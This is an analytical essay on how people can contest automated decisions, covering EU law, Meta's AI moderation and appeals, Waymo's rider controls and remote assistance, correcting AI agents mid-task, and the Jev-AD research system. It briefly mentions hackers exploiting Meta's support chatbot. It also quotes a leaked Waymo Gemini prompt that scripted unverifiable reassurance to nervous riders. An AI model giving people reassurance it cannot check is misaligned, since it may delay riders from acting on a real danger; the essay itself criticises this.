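| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 4: notice to sellers | Yes, when the marketplace closes the whole account, with exceptions |

The European Commission proposed changes to several of these laws in November 2025, in packages known as the Digital Omnibus. Article 22 was written as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions. The Commission wanted to replace this with a list of conditions under which operators may make such decisions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that this would abandon a general ban. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) also described the proposal as a shift away from a prohibition.

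Member states have reversed most of this. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the first compromise text among governments dropped the weakening of Article 22. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, redrafts the article but restores the right "not to be subject to" such decisions and keeps all three safeguards. It also helps operators by clarifying that a company would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it. People would keep the right to contest these decisions but might need to use it more often.

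None of this is law yet, and the existing Article 22 applies until the member states and the European Parliament agree. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can start only once Parliament has settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that to happen in February. A draft report from two parliamentary committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

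The Council's May draft would also keep the Platform-to-Business rules on suspensions and complaints. The Commission had wanted to repeal that regulation and keep those rules only until lawmakers amended other laws that refer to them. The package would not amend the Digital Services Act, so its Articles 17, 20 and 21 remain as they are.

Changes to the AI Act have moved faster. Parliament adopted its position on them in June 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, reports the Council's final approval. Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2026. The amendments set fixed dates for Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This duty affects how useful Article 86 is, because people who do not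 know that software was involved are unlikely to ask for an explanation of its role.

### When AI also decides the appeal

Reviewing afterwards was supposed to save human attention for disputed cases, but platforms are now automating part of that review too. In March 2026 Meta announced plans to let AI decide more often which accounts to ban and which images to remove. Some months later it laid off thousands of employees, including people who did this work, according to 凤凰网科技.

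Hanson and her husband had almost a million followers for their English lessons when Meta accused her of breaking its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed. A week later, Meta refused and told her that it would permanently delete all her information and that she could not ask for another review. The couple live in Portugal, where the Digital Services Act should have given them a further review by a dispute body. If no staff were involved in the refusal, it would also have breached Article 20 of the Act.

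Ault lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts, one of them for her dog. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She could reach only chatbots, which could not resolve the problem. Because she was in Canada, she had no right under the EU's rules to take her case to a dispute body.

Complaints about this are widespread. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often "more AI". More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for human review of appeals and more information about bans, though the group that started it also offers account recovery services. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation decisions, has "due process concerns" about the bans, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts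 are baffling* (Bell, 2026).

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10% more violations. He added that older AI tools had banned all five accounts that the New York Times had asked about. Meta's own figures may justify using the new tools for the initial decision, but they do not address the complaint about appeals, because a system that makes fewer mistakes than people can still fail to detect its own.

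Suppose a classifier wrongly removes 1,000 posts and every author appeals. A reviewer who spots 80% of such mistakes, whatever caused them, restores 800 posts. If the same model reviews the appeals with the same text and instructions, it will probably repeat most of its mistakes and restore very few posts. A different model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and it may not if both models learned from similar examples.

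New information can make even a second automated review worthwhile. The woman in Lyon could point to her friend's laughing reply, which the classifier never received, but not if the appeal consists of a single button. Dignum and colleagues propose a more demanding procedure, in which the person and the operator's representative take turns arguing. The person may argue, for instance, that a fact is false, that the operator chose the wrong rule or that it allowed a similar case. Each reply must be stronger than the argument it answers, and whoever runs out of strong arguments loses. The proposal is conceptual, and an operator would still have to decide which arguments count as stronger, but it would give the second review new material to examine.

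Human reviewers may not be independent either, because a moderator with only a few seconds per case may accept the software's label. Article 20's requirement for qualified staff therefore protects people only if those staff have the time and authority to disagree with the software.

### What a late reversal restores

When a platform reviews a removal afterwards, it can restore the post but not the readers the post lost in the meantime. If a post would get 80% of its readers on the first day, restoring it a week later recovers less than a fifth of them. In October 2026, about two weeks before the US midterm elections, Instagram blocked the account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. Meta apologised, but a political campaign cannot make up for lost days after the vote.

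Ströbele Romero (2026) describes this case in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* and reports that Meta's bans often affect queer and progressive accounts, which critics call censorship. Individual appeals are a poor way to test that accusation because each reviewer sees only one account.

Supporters of deciding first reply that this objection covers only the author's losses. If a post contains someone's home address, each hour of waiting gives more strangers time to copy it. The platform can restore a post it wrongly removed, but it cannot make an address private again once people have seen it. The Digital Services Act provides for both sides of the dispute, since Article 20 also lets people who reported a post complain if the platform decides to leave it up.

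Spam provides another reason to decide first. If a spammer with 10,000 accounts received a hearing for each one, every hearing would keep an advertisement online a little longer. The EU's lawmakers accepted this to some extent, and Article 17 does not require a statement of reasons for deceptive, high-volume commercial content. The exception makes sense only if the platform has identified the spam correctly. A small shop that the software mistakes for a spammer may lose its post without an explanation, although it needs one more than a spammer does.

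Making reversals easy also has risks. In May 2026 hackers exploited a flaw in Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, including the former account of the Obama White House. Someone who says Meta wrongly locked her out may be a thief, so a platform that accepts every such claim without checking will hand some accounts to thieves. Checking identity makes reviews slower for honest users.

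If a platform holds a post back while its author responds, readers cannot see it in the meantime, so for the author a day's hold is a one-day removal. The delay does little harm to a holiday photograph but may make a flood warning useless. Leaving the post up during the exchange shifts the risk to the people it targets. The case for acting first is therefore strongest when a post could do serious harm quickly and its author loses little from a short absence.

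This reasoning applies only to the urgent part of a decision. A platform that suspects fraud has reason to block an account immediately, but it rarely needs to delete twenty years of photographs right away. It could keep the data until the time for complaints and outside review has passed. A marketplace could freeze a suspected seller's payouts without cancelling orders that have already shipped, and an agency could stop increasing a disputed benefit before stopping the payments altogether.

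## The case for a stop button and a human on the line

A passenger whose car is heading for a closed road cannot wait a week for a review. Companies that run robotaxis, or driverless taxis, offer a quicker remedy by letting passengers end the ride early or call a member of staff. Passengers also choose the destination, but they have no say in how the car drives. Waymo's *Announcements*, a page of notices from the leading American operator, tells riders not to sit in the driver's seat or touch the steering wheel or pedals. Riders who do may permanently lose their accounts.

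The main argument for this arrangement is safety. A passenger sees only part of the road and may be drunk, late or frightened, while the car has sensors on all sides. A bad instruction could also injure people outside the car, who never agreed to let the passenger direct it.

A stop button also takes very little effort to use. A frightened passenger may be unable to put an objection into words but can still press a button.

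### The controls in a Waymo

A Waymo rider can change her destination by tapping "Edit trip" in the app and picking another drop-off point from a list or a map. The car stops where it can navigate well, so Waymo warns that she may have to walk the last part. She can also make up to four stops on one trip. Waymo charges a small fee for each additional stop, and the price may change with the distance. If the car arrives beside a puddle, she can tap "Pull ahead" and it will look for another spot nearby, but she cannot tell it what was wrong with the first spot or choose the second.

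She has much less influence over the route. The app shows it as a blue line before the ride, and the car may change it on the way, for example to avoid a busy junction. Waymo's help pages don't describe a way to ask for a different street. Waymo's *Freeway routes* recommends checking the preview before each ride, so a rider who dislikes freeways can decide not to book.

A detour does not cost her extra, because Waymo bases the fare on the most direct route. That removes one common reason for arguing with a taxi driver, whose meter keeps running during a detour. This pricing doesn't help a rider who gets carsick on hills or knows that a parade is about to block the road. She could add a stop on the street she prefers, but the car would pull over there and she would pay for the stop.

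To end the ride early, she taps "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen. The car then looks for a safe place to stop, and she can cancel the request while it looks. According to Waymo's *In-car features*, Support may call to check that everything is all right.

The button overrides the decision to continue, but the car still controls where and when it stops. InsideEVs' *The Passenger With 0 Survival Instinct Refusing To Stop The Car* explains that it will not brake hard in a moving lane or pull over where stopping is riskier than driving on. The article is about a Waymo in Los Angeles that drove through an arrest while police had their guns drawn. Many people who saw the video asked why the passenger had not stopped the car, but it left the scene after about 15 seconds, and a request to pull over might have parked it next to the suspect.

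The remaining control is a call to a person. According to Waymo's *Contact Support*, riders can get help at any hour by pressing a button on the screen or calling from the app. If neither works, Waymo advises riders to keep their phones handy so that it can call them.

### Gemini in Waymo

Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) announced in August that riders in the Ojai, a car Waymo designed for ride-hailing, can also talk to Google's chatbot, Gemini. After pressing an icon, riders can ask Gemini to change the temperature, find a coffee shop or explain the history of a monument outside the window.

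Gemini can also pass on a spoken request to pull over. Beyond that, according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, it has no control over the car's movement or route and no access to real-time driving data. A separate system, the Waymo Driver, makes the driving decisions.

The rider can therefore have a fluent conversation with one system while another drives. If she says the next street is closed, Gemini cannot check the road or reroute the car. It also cannot tell her why the car just changed lanes. To affect the drive, she has to turn what she knows into a request the controls accept, such as a new destination or a stop.

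An earlier version of the assistant had stricter instructions, which Wong found in the code of Waymo's app and published in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*. The system prompt, the text a company gives a model to govern its conversations, ran to more than 1,200 lines. Gemini had to refuse any request to change the car's speed, path or driving style, such as "Go faster," "Turn here" or "Drive more aggressively." It was to say that it could not control the Waymo Driver, reassure the rider that the car drove safely and perhaps offer the arrival time.

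The prototype could not stop the car either. It was instructed to direct most riders who asked to get out to the pull-over button or the app. The word "stop" alone was on a list of phrases for ending the conversation, and the scripted reply explained which button to press to end it. A rider who shouted "stop" at the car might have received this reply, although the prompt dealt separately with clearer requests such as "can you stop here?" If a rider wanted to get out on the other side of the street, Gemini was supposed to send her to the app. If she made the same impossible request three times, it was supposed to suggest another topic or the Support button.

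The prompt also barred Gemini from explaining, confirming or denying anything about the car's driving at that moment. This rule makes sense because a model without driving data would have to guess why the car had braked, and a plausible but made-up explanation would be worse than none.

The scripted reassurance is harder to defend. If a nervous rider said "That seems close," Gemini was to reply that the Waymo Driver could see all around the car and was designed to keep a safe distance. That describes how the car should behave, but Gemini could not check whether the car was doing so at that moment. A rider who had noticed a real danger might be slower to press "Pull over" after hearing the reply.

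The released assistant differs from the prototype, most clearly in that it accepts a spoken request to pull over. When Wong published the prompt, a Waymo spokeswoman said some features the company was trying out might never reach riders. The prompt is evidence of how Waymo considered handling objections, but today's Gemini may answer differently.

### A ride through a construction zone

On the night of 18 May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding a Waymo home to San Francisco's Mission District. About five minutes into their journey along Highway 101, they came to roadworks where several lanes merged. The car failed to merge, drove through the cones and sped up in the closed lane. A highway patrol car chased it, and Slade heard shouts of "Stop Waymo," according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

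Slade says the car reached 70 miles per hour and kept accelerating for about 20 seconds. The couple tried to reach someone at Waymo, but "no one was picking up," he said in an interview quoted in News Times' *20 seconds of terror* (2026). The car eventually left the freeway and pulled over in a residential street. A representative came on the line only after it stopped, said the ride had looked stressful and asked whether they wanted to continue. Waymo offered them three free rides worth up to $40 each, according to We Got This Covered's *California couple says their Waymo robotaxi blew through a construction zone*.

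Slade posted that night that "a remote operator or something" had told them to keep their seatbelts on just before the car sped up, according to Guessing Headlights, a motoring site. The voice may have been a recording. If it was a person, having a human on the line moments before the car drove into the closed lane did not help the couple.

It is unclear whether Slade pressed "Pull over," and the button might not have helped much by then. At 70 miles per hour, or about 31 metres per second, a car travels some 630 metres in 20 seconds. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 16 seconds and 245 metres to stop. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes about 6 seconds and 100 metres, but stops the car in a lane that construction trucks are using.

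The best time to object came earlier, while the car was still trying to merge. A human driver who heard "that lane is closed" at that point could have waited for a gap. Slade could see the signs, lights and cones. Waymo later acknowledged in its recall notice that its software had prioritized avoiding other hazards "and/or failed to recognize the construction zone." *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) reports that the recall covered nearly 4,000 cars.

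Slade's ride was one of seven such events in the San Francisco Bay Area that day. Koopman, who writes about self-driving car safety, lists six earlier ones in April, five of them on a single day, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events, then tried narrower measures, such as avoiding construction zones on its maps. It stopped freeway rides the day after Slade's ride. Koopman argues that Waymo relied on a quick fix that failed, as it had with flooded roads and stopped school buses. The company's review had not prevented a repeat, so on 18 May the passengers were among the few people who could still notice the mistake, and they had no way to tell the car.

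Waymo later resumed freeway rides, but the problem returned. According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a Waymo tried on 6 November to get around patrol cars holding back traffic on another Bay Area freeway. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and that Waymo paused freeway rides across the country.

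### What the human on the line can do

Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. The agents advise a car when it sends a request for help but do not steer it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Only a specialised team in the United States can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

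| Who | Power over the car |
|---|---|
| Rider | Changes the destination, adds stops, asks the car to pull over, calls Support |
| Remote assistance agent | Gives the car advice |
| Event Response Team | Handles crashes and police encounters; can move a stopped car |
| Police officer at the scene | Contacts Waymo through a code on the car; can drive it manually with Waymo's help |
| Cyclist or pedestrian | Has no control, though standing in the way usually stops the car |

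The agents' limited role protects riders from a bad connection or a careless adviser. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, told US Senator Ed Markey that its truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. All seven companies Markey questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But Markey's office notes that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

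Calling a person also takes time. A rider named Crawford, whose Waymo had turned into a construction zone and then into oncoming traffic, said it took him more than five minutes to reach someone who could help. By then he had been transferred and the connection was poor, so he said he would get out and deal with it himself, according to Motor1.

Delays are most likely when many cars run into trouble together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but some asked a human for confirmation first. These requests created a backlog that slowed some responses, according to a Waymo statement reproduced by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. If 150 cars ask for help at once and 70 agents need 30 seconds for each request, the last cars will wait a minute before an agent gets to them.

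A rider under attack may need the car to move, and a pull-over button can't help with that. When someone attacked a Waymo in San Francisco in January 2026, the passenger, Fulop, could only stay on the phone to Support and wait. Hoodline (2026) lists earlier cases in which a man covered a car's sensors and vandals spray-painted a car with three women inside. Each time the car stopped and stayed there. Attackers can stop the car just by standing close to it. Waymo has a reason not to let riders order the car forward, since it might run someone over, but a taxi driver could at least look for a gap or reverse.

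Police officers have more power than riders. At the scene of a shooting, people pleaded with an unresponsive Waymo to move. An officer scanned a code on its side and got into the car about 30 seconds later. With Waymo's help, he then took almost another minute to switch off the automated driving and take the car to a nearby garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

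California's 2026 rules give companies 30 seconds to answer emergency officials and two minutes to get their cars out of a zone that officials have marked. These limits suit a fire or a shooting that lasts an hour. They would not have stopped Slade's car, which left the construction zone long before two minutes were up.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, requires a way for occupants to ask the vehicle to stop. If the vehicle's safety depends partly on a remote operator, occupants must also be able to call the operator. Waymo's pull-over and Support buttons do roughly the same. A manufacturer can meet both requirements without letting anyone question the route.

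### Reaching a human in customer service

In customer service, the counterpart of the Support button is a right to speak to a person instead of a chatbot. A 2023 EU directive on financial contracts gives this right to consumers who deal with a bank or insurer through an automated online tool. They can ask for a human before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states had to apply the directive from June 2026. Spain went further in December 2025 with a law that requires large companies and providers of basic services to let customers speak to a person on request. In the US Senate, the proposed Keep Call Centers in America Act would require companies to disclose their use of AI and to transfer callers who ask to a human in the United States.

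If such rights covered social media, they would help someone like Jasmine Ault, who could reach only chatbots after Meta closed her accounts. They also spare people from having to persuade a chatbot that they need a human. Under the retail policy in *τ²-Bench*, the agent can transfer a customer only if it cannot handle the request itself. A customer who thinks the agent has misread her order may therefore have to keep arguing with it.

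But a bank employee with no more authority than the loan officer in Landau and Dempsey's example can only repeat the chatbot's refusal. For fully automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, guidelines from European data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and ability to change the decision. A customer-service law could add the same condition, for example by entitling the employee to put a cancellation on hold until someone has checked it.

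In customer service, a stop button and a human agent can often do everything a correction would, only more slowly, because the order stays unchanged while the agent reads the conversation. A moving car, however, can't be paused without consequences while someone reviews its decision.

### Stopping instead of correcting

Waymo's safety record is the strongest evidence for keeping passengers away from the driving. Sataua reports that, in the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If passengers could direct the cars, they would replace a driver that is safer on average with a less safe one.

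We can't tell from the average who is right when a passenger objects, because passengers object mostly when something looks wrong. But false alarms could still far outnumber real ones. Suppose that a car makes a dangerous mistake in 1 ride out of 100,000, that passengers notice and object to 80% of these mistakes, and that in 1 ride out of 500 a passenger objects without good reason. A million rides then produce 8 justified objections and 2,000 unjustified ones. A car that obeyed them all would make many bad manoeuvres to prevent a few dangerous mistakes.

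Instead of obeying, the car could treat "that lane is closed" as a reason to slow down and look again, and leave the lane only if its own sensors or a remote agent confirmed the closure. Each of the 2,000 false alarms would then delay the car by only a few seconds. Aurora's trucks already treat advice from staff this way. Passengers are less reliable than trained staff, but they are in the car and need no phone connection.

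The case against passenger control is also much stronger for some requests than for others. The prototype prompt grouped "Turn here" with "Go faster," but turning onto another street that the car can handle safely mostly affects the length of the ride. An operator could follow the principle behind New York's taxi rules and accept a different route or a lower speed where traffic allows it, but refuse to speed up or cut into a gap.

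Even those requests have drawbacks. A car that slows down whenever a passenger asks may hold up traffic, and a passenger may send it down a street where it is more likely to need help. Operators also have to find out who is speaking, since a child in the back seat or a voice on the radio could say "turn left." Carmakers building cars that take spoken driving instructions have to deal with all of these problems, which a company can avoid by offering only a button.

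The button gives the operator very little information. If 50 riders press "Pull over" on the same stretch of road, Waymo learns where they wanted to get out, but not whether they had seen cones, felt sick or changed their minds. Support can ask when it calls, and riders can leave feedback in the app. But a passenger's reason is most useful while the next car is still on its way to the same closed lane. On 18 May, a prompt report from the first of the seven cars might have warned some of the others.

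## The case for machines that take correction in conversation

If a passenger can tell the car why she wants it to stop, it may not need to stop. If she says that the lane ahead is closed, the car could slow down, check and move over. Supporters of the fourth position want the system that makes a decision to receive objections and change the decision when an objection is good. Waymo's cars do not work this way, because the chatbot that riders talk to does not drive the car.

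In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) say that a contestable AI system must explain its decisions, exchange messages with the person who objects, and be able to change a decision if the objection succeeds. The person must give grounds for the objection. Most existing explanation methods give a single answer and don't allow follow-up questions. Leofante and colleagues found that some researchers wanted people to be able to contest a system interactively while using it, but that nobody had a technical solution.

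Its main example is a bank that refuses loans to anyone without continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant can object to the refusal without knowing the reason. If she learns that her career break was the reason, she can show that her employer encouraged her to take it for training. If she can see the bank's rule, she can argue that it is unfair to people who take parental leave.

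For Leofante and colleagues, changing the decision may include revising the rule, for instance by adding an exception for training and parental leave. Most customers don't need this, and it is risky. A system that rewrote its rules after every convincing conversation would treat the next applicant differently because of what an earlier one had said. A safer system would make an exception in the one case and send the proposed rule to the bank's staff.

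People who can correct a machine by talking to it don't have to wait for a human, whereas Waymo's riders do when they call Support. Conversation also allows smaller changes than a stop button does, such as a different drop-off point or a gentler drive.

A customer who objects often supplies a fact that the system did not have, and the system can use that fact even if it is biased toward its first decision. However, the system that made the mistake also judges the complaint about it, an arrangement the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out for welfare hearings. A model may also give in to anyone who insists. An operator can offer a stop button and a human reviewer alongside conversation.

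### A message in the middle of a task

An AI agent works in a loop. A language model reads the context, which is all the text of the task so far, and writes the next step. If that step calls a tool, such as a browser or a program that sends email, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model then reads everything again and writes another step.

A message that the user types during this loop does not reach the model immediately, because the model is still working from the context it started with. The software may halt the model and discard the half-written step, or it may hold the message until the step ends. If a tool is running, the software either waits for it to finish or shuts it down. The software then adds the message to the context. The model reads it together with the original instructions and the results so far, and can make a new plan that keeps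 any work that is still useful. Researchers use benchmarks to test whether the model actually follows the correction.

Suppose the secretary of a sports club asks an agent to email its 400 members. The agent starts a script that sends 50 emails immediately and another 50 every 10 seconds. After 15 seconds she notices that the script is using last year's list. She needs 10 more seconds to type a message saying so.

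| What happens | Emails sent to the old list |
|---|---|
| She presses stop as soon as she notices, then explains | 100 |
| She types the message, and its arrival shuts down the script | 150 |
| She types the message, and it waits until the script has finished | 400 |

In the last case the secretary can write to the agent at any time, but her message has no effect on the emails. The agent's developers could fix this without changing the model by having the agent call the email tool separately for each batch. Her message would then enter the context after the third batch, and 250 members would not get the wrong email, even if messages always had to wait for a tool call to finish. An agent's decision window depends largely on how much it does in a single tool call.

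The example also shows why a conversation needs an override. Typing a reason takes longer than pressing a button, so it is often best to stop the agent first and explain afterwards. The agent can then resume where it stopped, using the right list.

### Interrupting, approving and planning together

Interrupting works only if the user is watching. Many people give an agent a task so that they can do something else, and the secretary might have come back to find all 400 emails sent.

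An agent can instead ask for approval before each step, which lets the user object every time but takes a lot of attention. If a task has 60 steps and each approval takes 5 seconds, approving them all takes 5 minutes, and by the fortieth the user may be clicking "yes" without reading. She can also catch a mistake only if the request shows it, which here means showing the name of the file and the first few addresses.

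In a third method, the user and the agent edit a plan before the work starts. The user can delete a step, change the order or add a condition, such as "show me the list first". Misunderstandings about the goal are easiest to correct at this point, because the agent has not yet done anything. But a plan cannot cover unexpected events, so the user needs another chance to object if, for example, the website turns out to charge a fee.

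Microsoft's Magentic-UI (2025), a research prototype of an agent that works in a web browser, combines these methods. The user and the agent first agree on a list of steps. While the agent works, the user can pause it, type a correction or take over the browser. The agent asks for approval before actions that may be hard to undo, so the user does not have to confirm every click.

This combination is sensible, but it depends on the agent recognising which actions are hard to undo. Clicking "Submit" may save a draft on one website and place an order on another. If the agent asks too rarely, it will make mistakes the user could have prevented, but she will get into the habit of approving everything if it asks too often.

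Some actions cannot be undone, however well the agent handles messages. It can restore an edited document if the software kept the earlier version, but it cannot remove an email from 150 inboxes. A deleted file is gone unless there is a backup. Money sent by bank transfer may come back only if the recipient agrees, and a password the agent has posted publicly is no longer secret, even if the post stays up for only a minute. In these cases, a correction can prevent further damage or lead the agent to start repairing it, for example by apologizing to the members or changing the password.

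Developers can therefore make agents easier to correct by changing the order of the work. An agent that prepares all 400 emails, shows the user three of them and only then sends the batch gives the user a long time to object, with almost no drawback. An agent that changes a flight can reserve the new seat before it cancels the old one, if the airline allows it.

None of these methods helps people outside the conversation. The members who receive the wrong email cannot message the secretary's agent.

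### How Jev-AD responds to a passenger

An agent on a computer can pause while it reads a message, but a car on a motorway keeps moving. In *Jev with Foresight*, Qu, Chen and Labi (2026) describe Jev-AD, a driving system designed to deal with a passenger's request while the car is moving. They have tested it only in simulation.

Large language models understand requests such as "Please drive gently, I get carsick easily", but they usually write out their reasoning first, which can take seconds. Jev-AD instead uses Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. When the passenger makes a request, Jev answers four questions about it in about 0.13 seconds:

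- Does it explicitly ask the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law?
- Is it unrelated to driving?
- How aggressively should the car drive, on a scale from "stop" to "as fast as possible"?
- Which manoeuvre does it ask for, if any: stopping, changing lanes to the left or right, or letting a merging vehicle in?

The car refuses a request if Jev's answer to the first question puts the probability of danger at 0.8 or more. It holds the request for clarification if the probability is from 0.2 up to 0.8. Below 0.2, it carries out the request, or ignores it if the probability that the request is unrelated to driving is at least 0.5. The car should refuse requests such as "Ram into the car next to us." "Stay glued to the bumper of the car ahead so nobody cuts in" fell into the middle range.

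These questions concern only the words of a request. A request that sounds harmless can still be dangerous at a particular moment, so the car also checks what would happen if it obeyed. Every half second it can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. For each action, a second, smaller language model predicts how the nearby vehicles would move over the next two seconds, including how their drivers would react. Ordinary code turns the predictions into short descriptions, such as a collision within 1.5 seconds. Jev then chooses the safe-looking action that best fits the passenger's request.

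One test used recorded traffic from a Californian freeway. The passenger asked to move left while another car was approaching in that lane at 18 metres per second. A version of Jev-AD without the predictions moved left at once and crashed 0.95 seconds later. The full Jev-AD waited a second and a half before moving left, following the request but choosing the moment itself, as a taxi driver would.

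### What the tests of Jev-AD found

The main test simulated cars merging onto a highway. Qu and colleagues ran each of 50 traffic scenes with five different instructions, one of which contained no request. Each scene had two automated cars, giving 500 results. They then repeated the test with one automated car among vehicles that followed recordings of real traffic. Jev made the decisions every time, and only the information it received changed.

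| What Jev received | Collisions, simulated merging | Collisions, replayed real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the scene | 26.0% | 48.2% |
| Predictions that assume other cars keep their speed and direction | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Predictions from the trained language model | 2.4% | 2.8% |

Most of the improvement came from having predictions at all. The simple method, which needs no AI, prevented collisions about as well as the trained model.

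The trained model had a different advantage, which matters more for passengers who object. It made the car better at stopping when asked. The simple method assumes that the car behind will not brake, so slowing down often looks dangerous. Cars using that method stopped in 90 of the 100 cases in which passengers asked them to, while cars using the trained model stopped in all 100. In replayed traffic, stopping took 3.4 seconds with the simple method and 1.8 with the trained model. A car may therefore fail to stop when asked because it predicts other drivers badly, even if it has interpreted the request correctly.

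In trials of 24 requests, some of them in Chinese, Jev-AD did what the passenger wanted 93% of the time. Qu and colleagues set the criteria for success in advance. For example, a request to go faster succeeded only if it raised the average speed by at least 2 metres per second. In most failures, the car sped up too little, or slowed almost to a stop when the passenger had asked only for a slower drive. In a separate test, the car completed 85% of the lane changes that were possible.

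Each driving decision took about 0.25 seconds. When a passenger changed her mind during the drive, the new request took effect after about one second. That would fit within the four seconds left in the earlier example of the closed side street. However, Jev reads text, so a real car would also have to transcribe her speech.

The system is also cheap. At two decisions a second, an hour of driving would cost about 26 cents in fees for Jev. Cost is therefore a weak argument against letting passengers speak to the car, at least when the alternative is hiring more people to answer their calls.

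The results are far from proof that a car could do this on a real road. A collision rate of 2.4% in drives of at most ten seconds would be unacceptable, even in the difficult merges the researchers chose. In eight of the 12 collisions, a car was trapped near the end of the ramp and every option had looked dangerous for some time. The system also received the exact positions of the other vehicles, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. Other researchers have tried spoken requests in a real vehicle in the Talk2Drive project, but Jev-AD has never controlled one.

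### Requests without reasons

Jev-AD handles corrections much better than objections. Its four questions suit an instruction such as "change to the left lane", but none covers whether the passenger has reported a fact. If she says "that lane is closed", Jev may still receive her words when it chooses the next action. But the model that predicts traffic uses only recorded vehicle movements, so it would continue to treat the lane as open. To act on her warning, the car would have to add the closure to its representation of the road.

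Suryana (2026) supports a broader design in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis from Delft. Suryana argues that a car should respond to human reasons in every part of its decision-making, "from perception and prediction to evaluation and control". On this view, a passenger's remark about a closed lane should inform both the car's perception and its choice of manoeuvre.

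Jev-AD does not reply to passengers either. In the simulation, it did not carry out the requests it held for clarification, so nobody knows how well it would ask a question or use the answer. A passenger whose request has no effect cannot tell whether the car misheard her, rejected the manoeuvre as illegal or was waiting for a gap. She may repeat herself or press the stop button when a reply such as "after this car" would have been enough.

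The conversation also includes only the people inside the car. If a passenger in a hurry asks for a faster drive, the cyclist ahead has no say. Suryana's thesis addresses this by building the reasons of several people into the software in advance. Suryana interviewed experts on automated vehicles about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to overtake a cyclist, and then built a layer that scores the car's possible paths by how well they fit the reasons of the people involved. The layer can work with existing driving software, so a manufacturer would not have to design a new controller. The layer gives the cyclist some protection, but she still depends on designers to guess her reasons correctly.

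A car could use both methods. The software would represent the cyclist's likely interests on every drive, and the passenger could add what she knows about the current drive.

### Tesla's plan for spoken driving commands

Tesla has promised its customers something similar. Its driving software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers the car while a human driver watches. The driver can take over at any time, so she has a stronger override than a Waymo rider, but she has no way to correct the software without taking over from it.

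A user asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, for a way to talk to the car as people talk to an Uber driver. The user wanted to tell Grok, the chatbot in Tesla's cars, things like "turn right here" or "Drop us off right here, we'll walk due to traffic". Musk replied in June 2026 that this would be ready "in about 3 months or so", according to ArenaEV's *This is when Tesla's FSD gets voice controls through Grok*. IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026) reports that a month later Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote "Working on it" to a journalist who wanted to tell the car which driveway to enter.

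Tesla does not appear to have shipped these commands by late November. According to its release notes of 1 September, reproduced by the tracking site Tessie in *Version 2026.27.200* (2026), Grok can add and edit destinations, make phone calls, play music and adjust the climate. Electrek's *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update* also lists the glovebox. The next major version of the driving software, v15, reached some early users on 21 November. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* does not list spoken driving commands among v15's features.

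For now, drivers have to use less direct methods. They can use a scroll wheel to change how fast the car tends to drive, and the screen to choose how it should park on arrival, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.15.6*. A driver who wants a different turn at a junction can sometimes influence the car by switching on the turn signal early, as IT之家 notes, but she can't use the signal to explain why, for example that a bridge is closed.

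Version 15 does make it easier to see when to object. Its screen shows the street around the car, with an arrow for the next turn and a mark on the parking space it has chosen. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *把“GTA”搬进汽车！特斯拉推送FSD v15* (2026), writes that the driver can tap any point on this view and the car will drive there. But when the reviewer Sawyer Merritt tapped a different parking space, nothing happened, according to Nedelea. He had to take control, select the space and switch the software back on before the car parked where he wanted. The two accounts may describe different functions. Merritt's experience shows that a driver can know what the car is about to do and still have to interrupt it to change one detail.

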